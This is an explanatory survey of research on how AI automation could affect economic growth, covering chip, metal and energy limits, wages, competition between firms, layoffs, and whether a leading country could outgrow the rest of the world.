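Binder argues that chips would not hold back an automated economy because they would be a small share of its capital, even on pessimistic assumptions. Investors can make up for long construction times by starting more chip plants earlier. If a plant takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, companies must plan for eight times today's demand, so the plants under construction will have seven times the capacity of those already running. The economy can afford this if chips are a small enough part of it.

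A reader of Binder's series objected that money may not be enough, because advanced chips depend on a very complex supply chain with long lead times, including lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes. Its suppliers would also have to double every year. The reader thought this might become the main bottleneck after about the fourth doubling, if not at the first, but on balance still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Another reader suggested that manufacturers could expand production of older kinds of chip much more easily.

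If factories can't run without advanced chips, a chip shortage would stop them even if chips are normally cheap. The broad categories in Binder's tables could hide such a shortage, and he says he has not studied chips in detail.

Recent growth only partly supports Binder. By the earlier estimate, the stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, well above one doubling. But some of that growth comes from better designs and from factories that used to make other chips, and neither can replace building new factories indefinitely.

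The amount of computing AI needs matters at least as much as the growth of supply. Binder's central figures imply that AI running on about ten million chips could do the thinking of all American workers. If AI needed a thousand times more computing, it would take about ten billion chips. Binder agrees that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, at least until they fell.

### Metals, oil and gas

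Metals would gradually become harder to mine. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings of the economy, miners would need two to three times as much capital per tonne of copper, nickel, lead or zinc, and about one and a half times as much for iron. These increases would lower his central growth rate of 0.79 a year by about 0.02. The effect is small because mining is only about 1% of output and a fast-growing economy mostly needs iron, which is plentiful.

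Copper, for example, gets more expensive to mine as the ore grade falls. In 1900 miners dug ore that was about 2% copper, and today's ore is about 0.5%. Halving the grade doubles the rock they have to crush for each tonne of metal. Binder expects the grade to fall to 0.37% when the economy is twice today's size, 0.25% at five times and 0.15% at ten times. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out, so miners would have to break down the rock chemically, using perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

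The economy needs to double only 3.3 times to reach ten times its current size. The figure of 0.02 a year may therefore be accurate for the first few years of very fast growth but badly wrong soon afterwards, unless manufacturers switch to other materials. They can often replace copper with aluminium. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

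Some scarcer metals are harder to replace. Dysprosium helps the magnets in powerful motors withstand heat, but to get enough, producers would have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Magnets made without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy. Another reader told Binder that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Gold is useful in electronics, but if the price were high, people would use less and recycle more.

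Oil is a more serious problem. Producers have extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels that Binder counts as recoverable, and he estimates that roughly 500 billion of the extracted barrels went into building today's factories, roads and other capital. Expanding the economy fourfold would therefore take about another 1,500 billion barrels for construction alone, which is nearly all the oil left. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times larger. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Companies can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, which would ease the oil shortage but not reduce emissions.

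### Growth on electricity

An economy that gave up fossil fuels could still grow quickly, but Binder thinks that at today's costs it would take closer to two years than one to double. A gas plant is cheap to build but needs fuel for as long as it runs, whereas almost all the cost of solar power comes at the start. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates that today's power industry takes about a month to produce enough to replace its own capital, and that one built from solar farms would take 19 months. Switching to solar would lower the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, with both rates excluding equipment that only human staff need. In Binder's calculations, growth would also be slower with nuclear power than with fossil fuels.

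The need for storage slows the expansion of solar power further. In reply to a reader, Binder agreed that reliable solar power would need more than four hours of batteries and that batteries can be expensive. His design for a fast-growing solar power system uses batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. They would return only about 55% of the electricity put into them. The design also needs one of their catalysts to last a year, but in tests it has lasted for hundreds of hours.

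In the long run, solar panels may be the only energy source that can drive growth by itself. *Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) compares several energy sources in a model of economic growth. Wood and crops need land, which is fixed. Coal needs more labour and machinery for every extra tonne. Oil can fail to sustain growth if each new well returns too little energy to drill enough others. Panels come from factories, so robots can use the power from existing panels to build more panels and robots. Growth continues as long as each panel yields enough energy to replace itself and leave a surplus.

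Researchers dispute how large that surplus is. Lemoine cites two studies in which a full renewable system produces about five units of energy for each unit put in, and others that find a higher and rising ratio. His own numerical work is unfinished. For very fast growth, how soon the energy comes back matters more than the lifetime total. A typical panel takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, and lasts for 25 years. In an economy that doubled every year, most of the panel's output would come too late to be of much use.

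At ordinary growth rates, the switch to clean power could help the economy. Arkolakis and Walsh (2025) find that it would relieve a "resource drag" that has slowed recent American productivity growth. This is compatible with Binder's result because clean power is expensive to build and almost free to run, which suits an economy growing 2% a year but hampers one trying to copy all its equipment every year or two.

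### How many doublings the Earth allows

Humanity uses energy at an average rate of about 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts. The table compares this with several limits. If energy use doubled every year, the last column would also give the number of years needed to reach each limit.

| Limit | Terawatts | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Known reserves of caesium and iodine, if all power came from Binder's solar design | About 100 | 2.5 |
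| Known copper reserves, for the same design | About 1,100 | 5.9 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth as much as doubling its carbon dioxide | About 1,900 | 6.7 |
| Binder's solar panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.4 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface | About 90,000 | 12.3 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth, including the atmosphere | About 200,000 | 13.4 |

The material limits are the least firm. Iodine is available from seawater, and engineers could probably design panels without caesium. By Binder's figures, known copper reserves would run out before panels covered a fifth of the land. His statement that copper would become scarce only once panels covered most of the land holds only if miners can find and extract most of the five to six billion tonnes that geologists think exist, including undiscovered deposits.

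Waste heat is a firmer limit because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have heated the ground anyway, but fossil fuels and nuclear power, including fusion, add new heat. This added heat is now only about 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Between six and seven doublings would bring it to 3.7 watts, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

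Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion*, expect energy rather than materials to be the final limit. They think energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, or 10 to 13 doublings. They also note that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or mined more efficiently. But those economies took decades to double, and one that doubled every year would have to find substitutes in months.

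If energy use grew 2% a year, it would take about 470 years to match all the sunlight reaching the Earth. It would take 13 years if energy use doubled every year, and 27 if it doubled every two years. Greater efficiency would add little in heavy industry. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, so even perfect plants would allow just one more doubling of metal output with the same energy.

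Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* considers this kind of path, in which growth is explosive for a while and then slows as land or energy runs short. People might also choose to stop much earlier. If they allowed solar panels on only 1% of the land, Binder's design would supply 60 terawatts, less than two doublings from today. Further growth would need panels at sea, nuclear power or industry in space.

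### People and machines competing for the same resources

A machine that does human work also needs energy and space to generate it. In Binder's central case, the computing and robotics that replace one manual worker draw about 340 watts, which nine square metres of the solar panels he assumes could supply. Growing one person's food takes around 2,000 square metres of cropland. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing, the machine would still use less than 250 square metres. A landowner would often earn more by renting out a field to power machines than to grow food.

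Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models how such machines would affect wages. At first, computers do only a few jobs and make people more productive at the rest, so wages rise. Once computers can replace people in most jobs, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, and wages fall as fast as computer prices. In Hanson's example, those prices halve every two years, so a $70,000 salary would shrink to about $2,200 in a decade. The economy would meanwhile double every 18 months. Wages could drop below what a person needs to survive if machines cost less to keep than people do.

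Hanson's model does not include land or energy explicitly. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) shows why resources that machines can't make matter so much. Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and labor, and 100 people work on 100 plots. They produce 100 units, half of which goes to workers and half to landowners. Now add 300 machines that work as well as people. Output doubles to 200, and landowners' income rises from 50 to 100. The other 100 units are divided equally among 400 workers, 300 of them machines, so people's total wages fall from 50 to 25 and the remaining 75 is paid for the machines' work.

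The outcome is different if factories can make the other input. If the 100 plots are replaced with 100 pieces of equipment, and factories raise that number to 400 along with the workforce, output rises to 400 and each person earns as much as before. In this model, automation alone need not lower wages in the long run, but automation combined with a fixed supply of land or energy does. Korinek (2021) concludes that the gains would first go to people with scarce skills or existing capital, and eventually to the owners of land and energy.

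Living costs could rise as wages fell. If machine owners bid up the price of land and electricity, food and housing would become more expensive even as manufactured goods became cheaper. Electricity and industrial sites near power lines would become expensive first. The effect on farmland would probably come late, because 1% of the world's land could supply more than three times today's energy.

Ownership can reverse this result. If the 100 people in the example also owned the land and the machines, they would receive all 200 units, less the cost of making and running the machines. Hanson likewise finds that people's incomes could rise quickly if they kept a fixed share of all capital. He also considers jobs in which customers insist on being served by a human. If those jobs kept even a fifth of labour's original share of output, wages would grow with the economy, which would double every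 27 months instead of every 18.

Transfers could protect people who own nothing. In the example, a tax of 25 units on landowners would restore everyone's wages and still leave the landowners with 75 units, more than they had before automation. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that governments can tax such windfalls without discouraging production, because the owners did nothing to earn them and the land would exist anyway. The same is true of machines built before the windfall. But a tax that also fell on new machines would discourage people from building them, and tax officials may find it hard to tell old machines from new ones.

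The form of the payment also matters. If rents doubled each time the economy did, a fixed income would pay for only 1/32 as much land after five doublings. An income set as a share of the rent from land and energy would rise with those rents.

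## When does competition displace firms and workers that do not adopt AI?

Cheap machines can push down wages only if employers use them, and competition is the usual reason to expect that they will. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that once robots cost a twentieth as much as people, companies that refuse them will go bankrupt. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs, a rival that pays a twentieth as much for labour can do the same work for 43% of the firm's total cost. The rival can undercut the firm, or charge the same price and spend the difference on expanding. Either way, the firm has to adopt robots too or shrink.

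Whether competition displaces firms that do not adopt AI depends on several conditions. Someone must be able to start or expand a firm that uses AI to offer cheaper work, which may take a licence, a factory or a lot of money. Existing firms must be slow to imitate it, because if they all adopted AI at once, workers might lose their jobs but no firm would lose customers to another. Buyers must be able to tell that the cheaper work is good enough. They must also be free to switch suppliers, unlike a company halfway through a ten-year software contract.

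The market for AI models meets these conditions unusually well, and models lose share within weeks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks the revenue shares of paid models on one platform. A model's share was on average about 23% lower in the four weeks after a rival released a comparable or better model than in the four weeks before. It fell by about as much when the model's own developer released a successor. Comparable rivals arrive almost every week, so these figures can't isolate the effect of any single release, but they show how fast customers move when switching is easy.

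In most markets, buyers find quality harder to judge. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI takes over measurable work first, however prestigious that work is. They note that the first widely used systems produced things people can check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. Nobody can check a bridge design that quickly, so a cheap newcomer will struggle to prove that its bridges are safe. Catalini and colleagues also warn that competition may push firms to use AI work that nobody has checked, since the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk.

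### The competition equations

The overtaking rule compares two growth rates but includes no limit on the market. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which ecologists use for species that share food or space, add ceilings and rivalry. Let N be the newcomer's sales and M the incumbent's:

growth rate of N = r × (1 − (N + aM) / K)

growth rate of M = s × (1 − (M + bN) / L)

The rates r and s are how fast each would grow in an empty market, and the ceilings K and L are the most each could sell if the other did not exist. The coefficient a measures how much of the newcomer's room each unit of the incumbent's sales takes up, and b measures the same effect of the newcomer on the incumbent. If a and b are both zero, neither affects the other's sales, and each follows its own logistic curve.

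Suppose the newcomer's ceiling is 100, the incumbent's is 50, and a is 0.5. The outcome then depends on b.

| Newcomer's effect on the incumbent (b) | Newcomer's final sales | Incumbent's final sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 94 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 or more, including 1 | 100 | 0 |

An incumbent survives competition from a newcomer only if b × K is less than L, where K is the number of units the newcomer sells, L is the number the incumbent could sell without competition, and b is the number of sales the incumbent loses for each unit the newcomer sells. Suppose K is 100 and L is 50. If b is 1, the newcomer takes up twice the incumbent's room in the market, so the incumbent disappears. If b is 0.3, the newcomer takes up only 30 of the incumbent's 50 units, and both survive.

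The growth rates r and s don't affect the final sales in the table, but they do determine how long the losing firms last. Doubling both rates only makes everything happen twice as fast. When b is 1 and the newcomer is near its ceiling, the incumbent shrinks at a rate close to s. It takes about 23 years to lose half its sales if s is 3% a year, and a little over two years if s is 30%. Real firms with debts and fixed costs can fail much sooner.

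If a is also above 2 and b is above 0.5, the winner depends on who starts out larger. An incumbent already at its ceiling could then keep a small newcomer out permanently, no matter how fast the newcomer would grow in an empty market.

In *A Dynamic Model of Competition*, Escobido (2009) uses a coefficient equal to a growth rate multiplied by a or b, so growth rates appear in his survival conditions. Growing faster can save an incumbent only if this coefficient stays the same, which means that b falls in the version above.

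Escobido's example of survival in a niche is the mainframe computer, which kept part of the market after personal computers took most of it. He also explains why a constant b can mislead. Makers of 3.5-inch disk drives first sold them for portable computers, while desktops used 5.25-inch drives. The smaller drives then improved and took the cheaper end of the desktop market. An AI legal service might likewise begin with clients who cannot afford a lawyer and later compete for those who can. A forecaster who estimated b from the service's early years would wrongly conclude that lawyers were safe from displacement.

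### Attempts to fit the equations to AI and jobs

Idrisi, Geteye and Shanmugasundaram (2024), in *Modeling the Complex Interplay*, treat jobs as prey and AI as a predator. In their equations, AI destroys jobs but declines without them, and neither has an upper limit. They describe the equilibrium as stable, but their calculation shows jobs and AI rising and falling around it in endless cycles. Escobido had already objected to using this kind of model for technologies, because they rarely need their rivals to exist and have never shown such permanent cycles. Idrisi and colleagues also compare different parameter values instead of estimating them from data.

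*Governance of Technological Transition* (Wang and Hu, 2026) does use data, from China between 2016 and 2023, and reaches the opposite conclusion. In its results AI is the prey, meaning that AI stimulates investment and wages, which in turn hold AI back slightly. But the paper estimates three parameters per equation from only seven year-to-year changes. It measures AI by the funding that AI companies raised, which reflects investors' enthusiasm as much as AI use. Investment and wages rose every year in that period, so the fit can't separate AI's influence from ordinary growth.

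The fitted numbers are also implausible. They imply that AI funding would settle at 187 or 198 billion yuan, although it had already reached 214 billion in 2023, and that without AI, a very small Chinese wage bill would grow 88-fold in a year. Neither study is a sound basis for predicting which jobs or firms will survive.

### What protects incumbents

An incumbent's customers give it a head start in using AI. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares an established software company with an entrepreneur who has the same AI. The company can immediately use the AI to answer support requests because it already has a product, a queue of customers and a standard for a good answer. The entrepreneur can use it to write code more cheaply, but still has to find out whether anyone wants the product, make it reliable and sell it.

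Data and trust help incumbents as well. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on their ability to check AI's work and pay for its mistakes. An insurer with thirty years of claims records can test an AI's judgement against past outcomes and has the money to cover errors. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, adds that AI favours large firms because it costs a lot to develop, costs little to copy and often improves with use, but that it also makes starting a business easier.

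Licences can lower a newcomer's ceiling. If they lowered it from 100 units to 40 in the example, the incumbent would survive, selling 20 units while the newcomer sold 30, even with b at 1. Capital can also protect an incumbent, by letting it survive a price war. Capital matters more in steelmaking than in software, because a small team with AI can now produce software cheaply.

An incumbent's strongest protection is probably that it can adopt AI too. If adoption raised the incumbent's sales ceiling from 50 to 120 units, the incumbent would still sell 40 units while the newcomer sold 80. Large firms already use AI more than most small ones. But a firm that adds AI to its old procedures may get only a small part of the gain.

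A few firms may do well by refusing to use AI. In January 2026 the games company Larian said it would not use generative AI in its next *Divinity* game. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, interprets this as a way to stand out in a market full of machine-made work. The essay is less optimistic about the big studios, because their typical products are the easiest for AI to imitate and their production rules discourage experiments. Refusing to use AI is also a selling point only while most competitors use it.

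### Are AI-based newcomers taking market share?

Nobody appears to publish the share of sales going to AI-based newcomers, so the evidence is indirect. More people are starting businesses, and Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which new firms became 10 to 20% more common in industries where AI can help people found a company.

Many of these businesses are very small. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds a sharp rise in launches, mostly by people working alone. Teams still account for a large share of the highest-ranked launches, and that share grew after generative AI arrived, so AI seems to have made entering a market much easier than succeeding in it.

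Newcomers' extra activity has not yet appeared in employment figures. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries more exposed to language models did not hire more at new workplaces, nor did they clearly lose more jobs at existing ones. Between late 2022 and early 2026, existing workplaces shed jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment. The figure was 14.7% in industries one standard deviation more exposed than average, a difference well within the margin of error. Employment is an imperfect measure, because a newcomer that relies on AI could take many customers while hiring very few people.

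Past turnover between firms was slow but large. By 1998, firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of American private payroll jobs. Much of that was ordinary turnover, which happens without any major invention. In the industries most exposed to automation, older firms had lost noticeable ground by 1982, but the gains of newer firms were still too uncertain to measure in 1998. If AI follows the same pattern, job losses at established firms will appear in the statistics years before the gains of the firms that replace them.

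### The layoff trap

Competition can displace workers even when no firm gains an advantage over its rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, but the displaced worker's lost spending reduces sales at every firm in the industry, so the automating firm bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

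Take seven firms, with a task that costs £100 when a person does it and £30 when AI does, a saving of £70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining £70 on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry £35 in sales, of which the firm responsible loses a seventh, or £5. Automation also becomes harder as a firm does more of it, so each firm stops at:

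share of tasks automated = (saving − firm's own lost sales) / difficulty

With the difficulty set at £100, each firm automates (70 − 5) / 100, or 65%, of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full £35 and automate only (70 − 35) / 100, or 35%.

| | Firms decide together | Firms decide separately |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 35% | 65% |
| Rise in profit per £100 of original wages | £6.10 | £1.60 |
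| Fall in workers' income | 25% | 46% |

Owners and workers would both be better off in the first column. But a firm that held back alone would forgo the savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. With very many firms, the rise in profit disappears. A monopolist would choose 35%, because it would bear the whole loss.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI worsens the race to automate if it raises output per task, because each firm then also hopes to gain customers from the others, and these hoped-for gains cancel out. A basic income would support workers but wouldn't change how much firms automate. A tax on each automated task equal to the sales rivals lose because of it, £30 in the example, would reduce automation to 35%.

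These results depend on strong assumptions, including that there is only one industry, so money that owners spend elsewhere counts as lost. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one would reduce spending in all of them. But owners' extra spending would also spread across industries. In an extension of their model, if owners spent half their profits within the industry, the seven firms would automate 61% of tasks, so owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

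The model also covers a single period, which leaves no time for displaced workers to move into new kinds of job. If those jobs paid more than the old ones, firms would automate too little. The comparison of profits leaves out what customers gain when prices fall. Because all the firms are identical, none fails. The model can therefore explain why firms might lay off too many people, but not which firms would lose out. Its clearest prediction is that profits would fall during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test that prediction.

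### When comparative advantage stops protecting wages

People could still find work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least by doing a job has the comparative advantage in it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a Noahpinion post by the economics writer Noah Smith, gives an example. In an hour, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would sacrifice $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

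The doctor's pay depends on computing power staying scarce. She does a fifth of what the AI would do in an appointment, so nobody will pay her more than a fifth of the price of the computing power it would use. At $2,000 per appointment, that limit is $400, which doesn't affect her because her work is worth less. If chip makers expanded production until the price fell to $100, she could charge at most $20.

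*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the same result for a whole economy. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo also thinks much human work may never be important enough to automate. That would preserve jobs, but not necessarily their pay.

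Smith replies that the price of computing power need not collapse, because a richer society will find ever more valuable uses for it. He adds that each generation of chip factory costs far more than the last. But when producers can keep increasing supply, competition tends to push the price towards the cost of production, however valuable the uses are. His argument is therefore strongest while chip makers can't keep up with demand, or if governments limit data centres, as he now favours.

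Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough for investment in equipment to keep pace. Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not a wage anyone can live on. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, though he thinks rapid innovation could keep wages up for a while.

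Falling wages could keep firms without AI in business, but their workers would bear the loss. Farmers kept using horses instead of tractors while farm wages were low, and a restaurant could keep its cooks if their pay fell to the cost of a machine that did the same work.

### Can restraint last?

Binder doubts that any limit on automation could hold everywhere, since investors could build wherever the rules allowed. A country that gave up robots would soon have a far smaller industrial base than one that kept them. Binder expects that "someone would say yes" because the temptation to allow automation would never fade.

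Some limits have lasted even though breaking them was profitable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. When emissions of one of these chemicals rose again in the 2010s, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The treaty had advantages that a limit on AI might lack: industry had substitutes, members restricted trade with outsiders, and anyone could measure the results in the air.

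A country can also keep its limits on a practice when another country allows it. Iran has let people sell a kidney since the late 1980s, and almost every other country still forbids it. But Iran's policy puts little economic pressure on its neighbours, whereas a country with automated factories could undercut other countries' exports.

Restraint by some firms can also reduce automation when others carry on. In the layoff model, if five of the seven firms agreed to act together, they would automate 45% of their tasks while the other two stayed at 65%, lowering the average from 65% to 51%. The agreement would be hard to maintain, since any one of the five could gain about £2 per £100 of original wages by leaving, and the others might not notice. A law avoids this problem because a tax office can demand records that a rival can't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could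 drive automation abroad, and suggest charging imports for that automation at the border.

Limits on AI are easiest to keep for services that people have to buy locally, such as surgery. A factory that obeys a limit on robots has to compete with foreign factories that don't, and its government may worry about falling behind a rival power.

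## Could the leading country outgrow all the others?

How much a country loses by falling behind depends on whether growth is steady or still speeding up. Suppose two countries are the same size, and each can double its output every year once it has automated production, roughly the pace Binder estimates. If one automates two years before the other, it will be four times as large when the second starts, and will stay four times as large while both keep doubling every year. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a two-year lead would make it only 6% larger.

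Now suppose each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. The leader is five times as large as the follower when the follower starts. That ratio rises to nearly nine after one year, 30 after two years and 150 after two and a half. The follower stays two years behind on the same path, but the leader completes more and more doublings in those two years.

### From a head start to 99% of world output

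Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that works on how to prepare for very advanced AI. He asks whether the country leading in AI could gain enough power to dominate the world just by growing, without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

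In his simplest version, countries neither trade nor copy each other, and a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead on the same growth path. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival and gives it more than 99% of their combined output.

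Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow all the others, because countries that trade with each other grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest combined. Davidson thinks AI could raise the US share of world output to about 70%, by analogy with the eightfold rise in Britain's share around the Industrial Revolution. The analogy is loose, since Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900 and never came near half.

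The United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output. Their shares in Davidson's figures add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Japan, with 4%, left. Members might also worry about being left behind later, because if 51 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

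No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two-thirds. The leader would still produce most of the world's output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in 19 months. But a leader that relied heavily on imported chipmaking machines might lose more than the others. If it started with 60% of world output and lost five-sixths of its own while the others lost two-thirds, its share would fall to 43%.

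Davidson is more convinced by a different objection, that technology leaks to other countries. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting methods that others had invented. A customer of an AI system can train another model on its answers, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. AI also needs factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany.

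American companies would compete for such business even if it reduced their country's share of future output. To prevent that, the government would have to forbid profitable sales, even though competition already pushes governments to permit more AI. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably produce more than 99% of world output, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips so that it can outgrow authoritarian countries.

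### Can copying keep pace?

Critics of Davidson's view think copying would be far too slow to matter. Suppose AI lets the leader develop technology 100 times as fast as today, while foreign engineers still need two years to take apart a new machine and learn to make it. By the time they finish, the leader has made 200 years of progress at today's pace, and their copy is obsolete. Spying would also become harder if AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets.

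Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too. Copying starts from a finished product, so AI should speed it up at least as much as it speeds up invention. With AI as good as the leader's, the two years needed to copy would shrink to about a week. If the followers' AI made their engineers only ten times faster, copying would take about ten weeks, and the leader would make 20 years' worth of progress in that time.

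Who is right therefore depends mainly on how far behind the followers' AI is. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's economists, cites a Microsoft estimate from late 2025 that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. An 11-month lag amounts to a little less than a factor of two in output if output doubles every year, but a factor of about 2,000 if it doubles every month.

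Followers' chances also depend on who sells the best AI. If several companies sold it abroad, foreign firms could use it to copy the leader's other products, but a sole supplier could refuse to let them. Existing manufacturers also have some bargaining power. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months for a second AI company to catch up. If factories take about a year to double, followers probably have time to copy a lot. The critics' case is much stronger if factories, as well as software, can double within weeks.

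### Making a lead permanent

A leader confined to the Earth would eventually run into limits on energy and land, and other countries could then catch up. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could escape these limits by claiming resources that nobody yet owns, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while temporarily far ahead could make its lead permanent.

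It is less clear that space could create such a lead. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, unless whoever arrived first could keep the others out. Davidson leaves military responses aside, which is a large omission. The American economy is roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. A much richer country might find a way to disable those weapons, but economic growth alone wouldn't be enough.

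Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. If it had $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion or so. If its capital doubled every year instead, it would reach only $1.7 trillion by the end of the nine months. Davidson at first thought a company was unlikely to overtake the world, but later decided it was more plausible because the company might start with AI well beyond AGI.

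### When a lead feeds on itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models the same question for RAND with a leader and a follower. The two differ in capability (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does) and computing infrastructure. Each gap tends to close by itself as the follower copies and invests, but a gap in one can also widen the others. Sytsma finds three routes to a lasting advantage:

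- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, so the capability gap widens by itself.
- In a "development flywheel", using AI widely generates experience that improves it, and better AI is then used more widely.
- In a "hardware moat", the leader spends its extra income on computing infrastructure, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more.

While computing power is plentiful and there is no intelligence explosion, the lead keeps growing if:

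learning from use × extra use from better AI > closing rate of capability gap × closing rate of deployment gap

The table gives the values Sytsma uses to illustrate a lead that fades and two that grow.

| | Lead fades | Development flywheel | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly closing rate of capability gap | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.1 (it widens) |
| Yearly closing rate of deployment and infrastructure gaps | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
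| Learning from use | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Extra use from better AI | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reinvestment of income in infrastructure | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Severity of hardware shortages | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Productivity of AI relative to a person | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In the first column, the left side of the condition is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead fades. Each gap would halve in less than three years if nothing else affected it. In the second column, the left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows even though the follower copies almost as fast as in the first.

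Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs included an intelligence explosion. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In this model, whether a lead lasts thus depends much more on the feedback than on the size of the head start.

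These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the inputs Sytsma chose. Sytsma let the capability gap's own growth rate vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. The model also leaves out trade and assumes that the follower copies no faster when it is far behind and has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying did speed up at large gaps, the gap could become very large but stay finite instead of growing endlessly.

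An intelligence explosion could make it much harder for a follower to stop the leader from pulling ahead. According to a shorter article also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one. Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer and then severely restricted the leader's access to chips and infrastructure. The restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one.

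Countries with similar AI models can therefore still diverge economically. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, a much clearer lead than its 11-month lead in capability. However, that figure comes from a sample covering only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

More conventional economic models produce far smaller changes. In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) simulate automation that raises capital's share of income ten times as fast as in recent years. With 2024 demographics, the United States produces 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%. The American share is about the same as today, although they describe the result as American "hegemony".

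### What a late start would cost poorer countries

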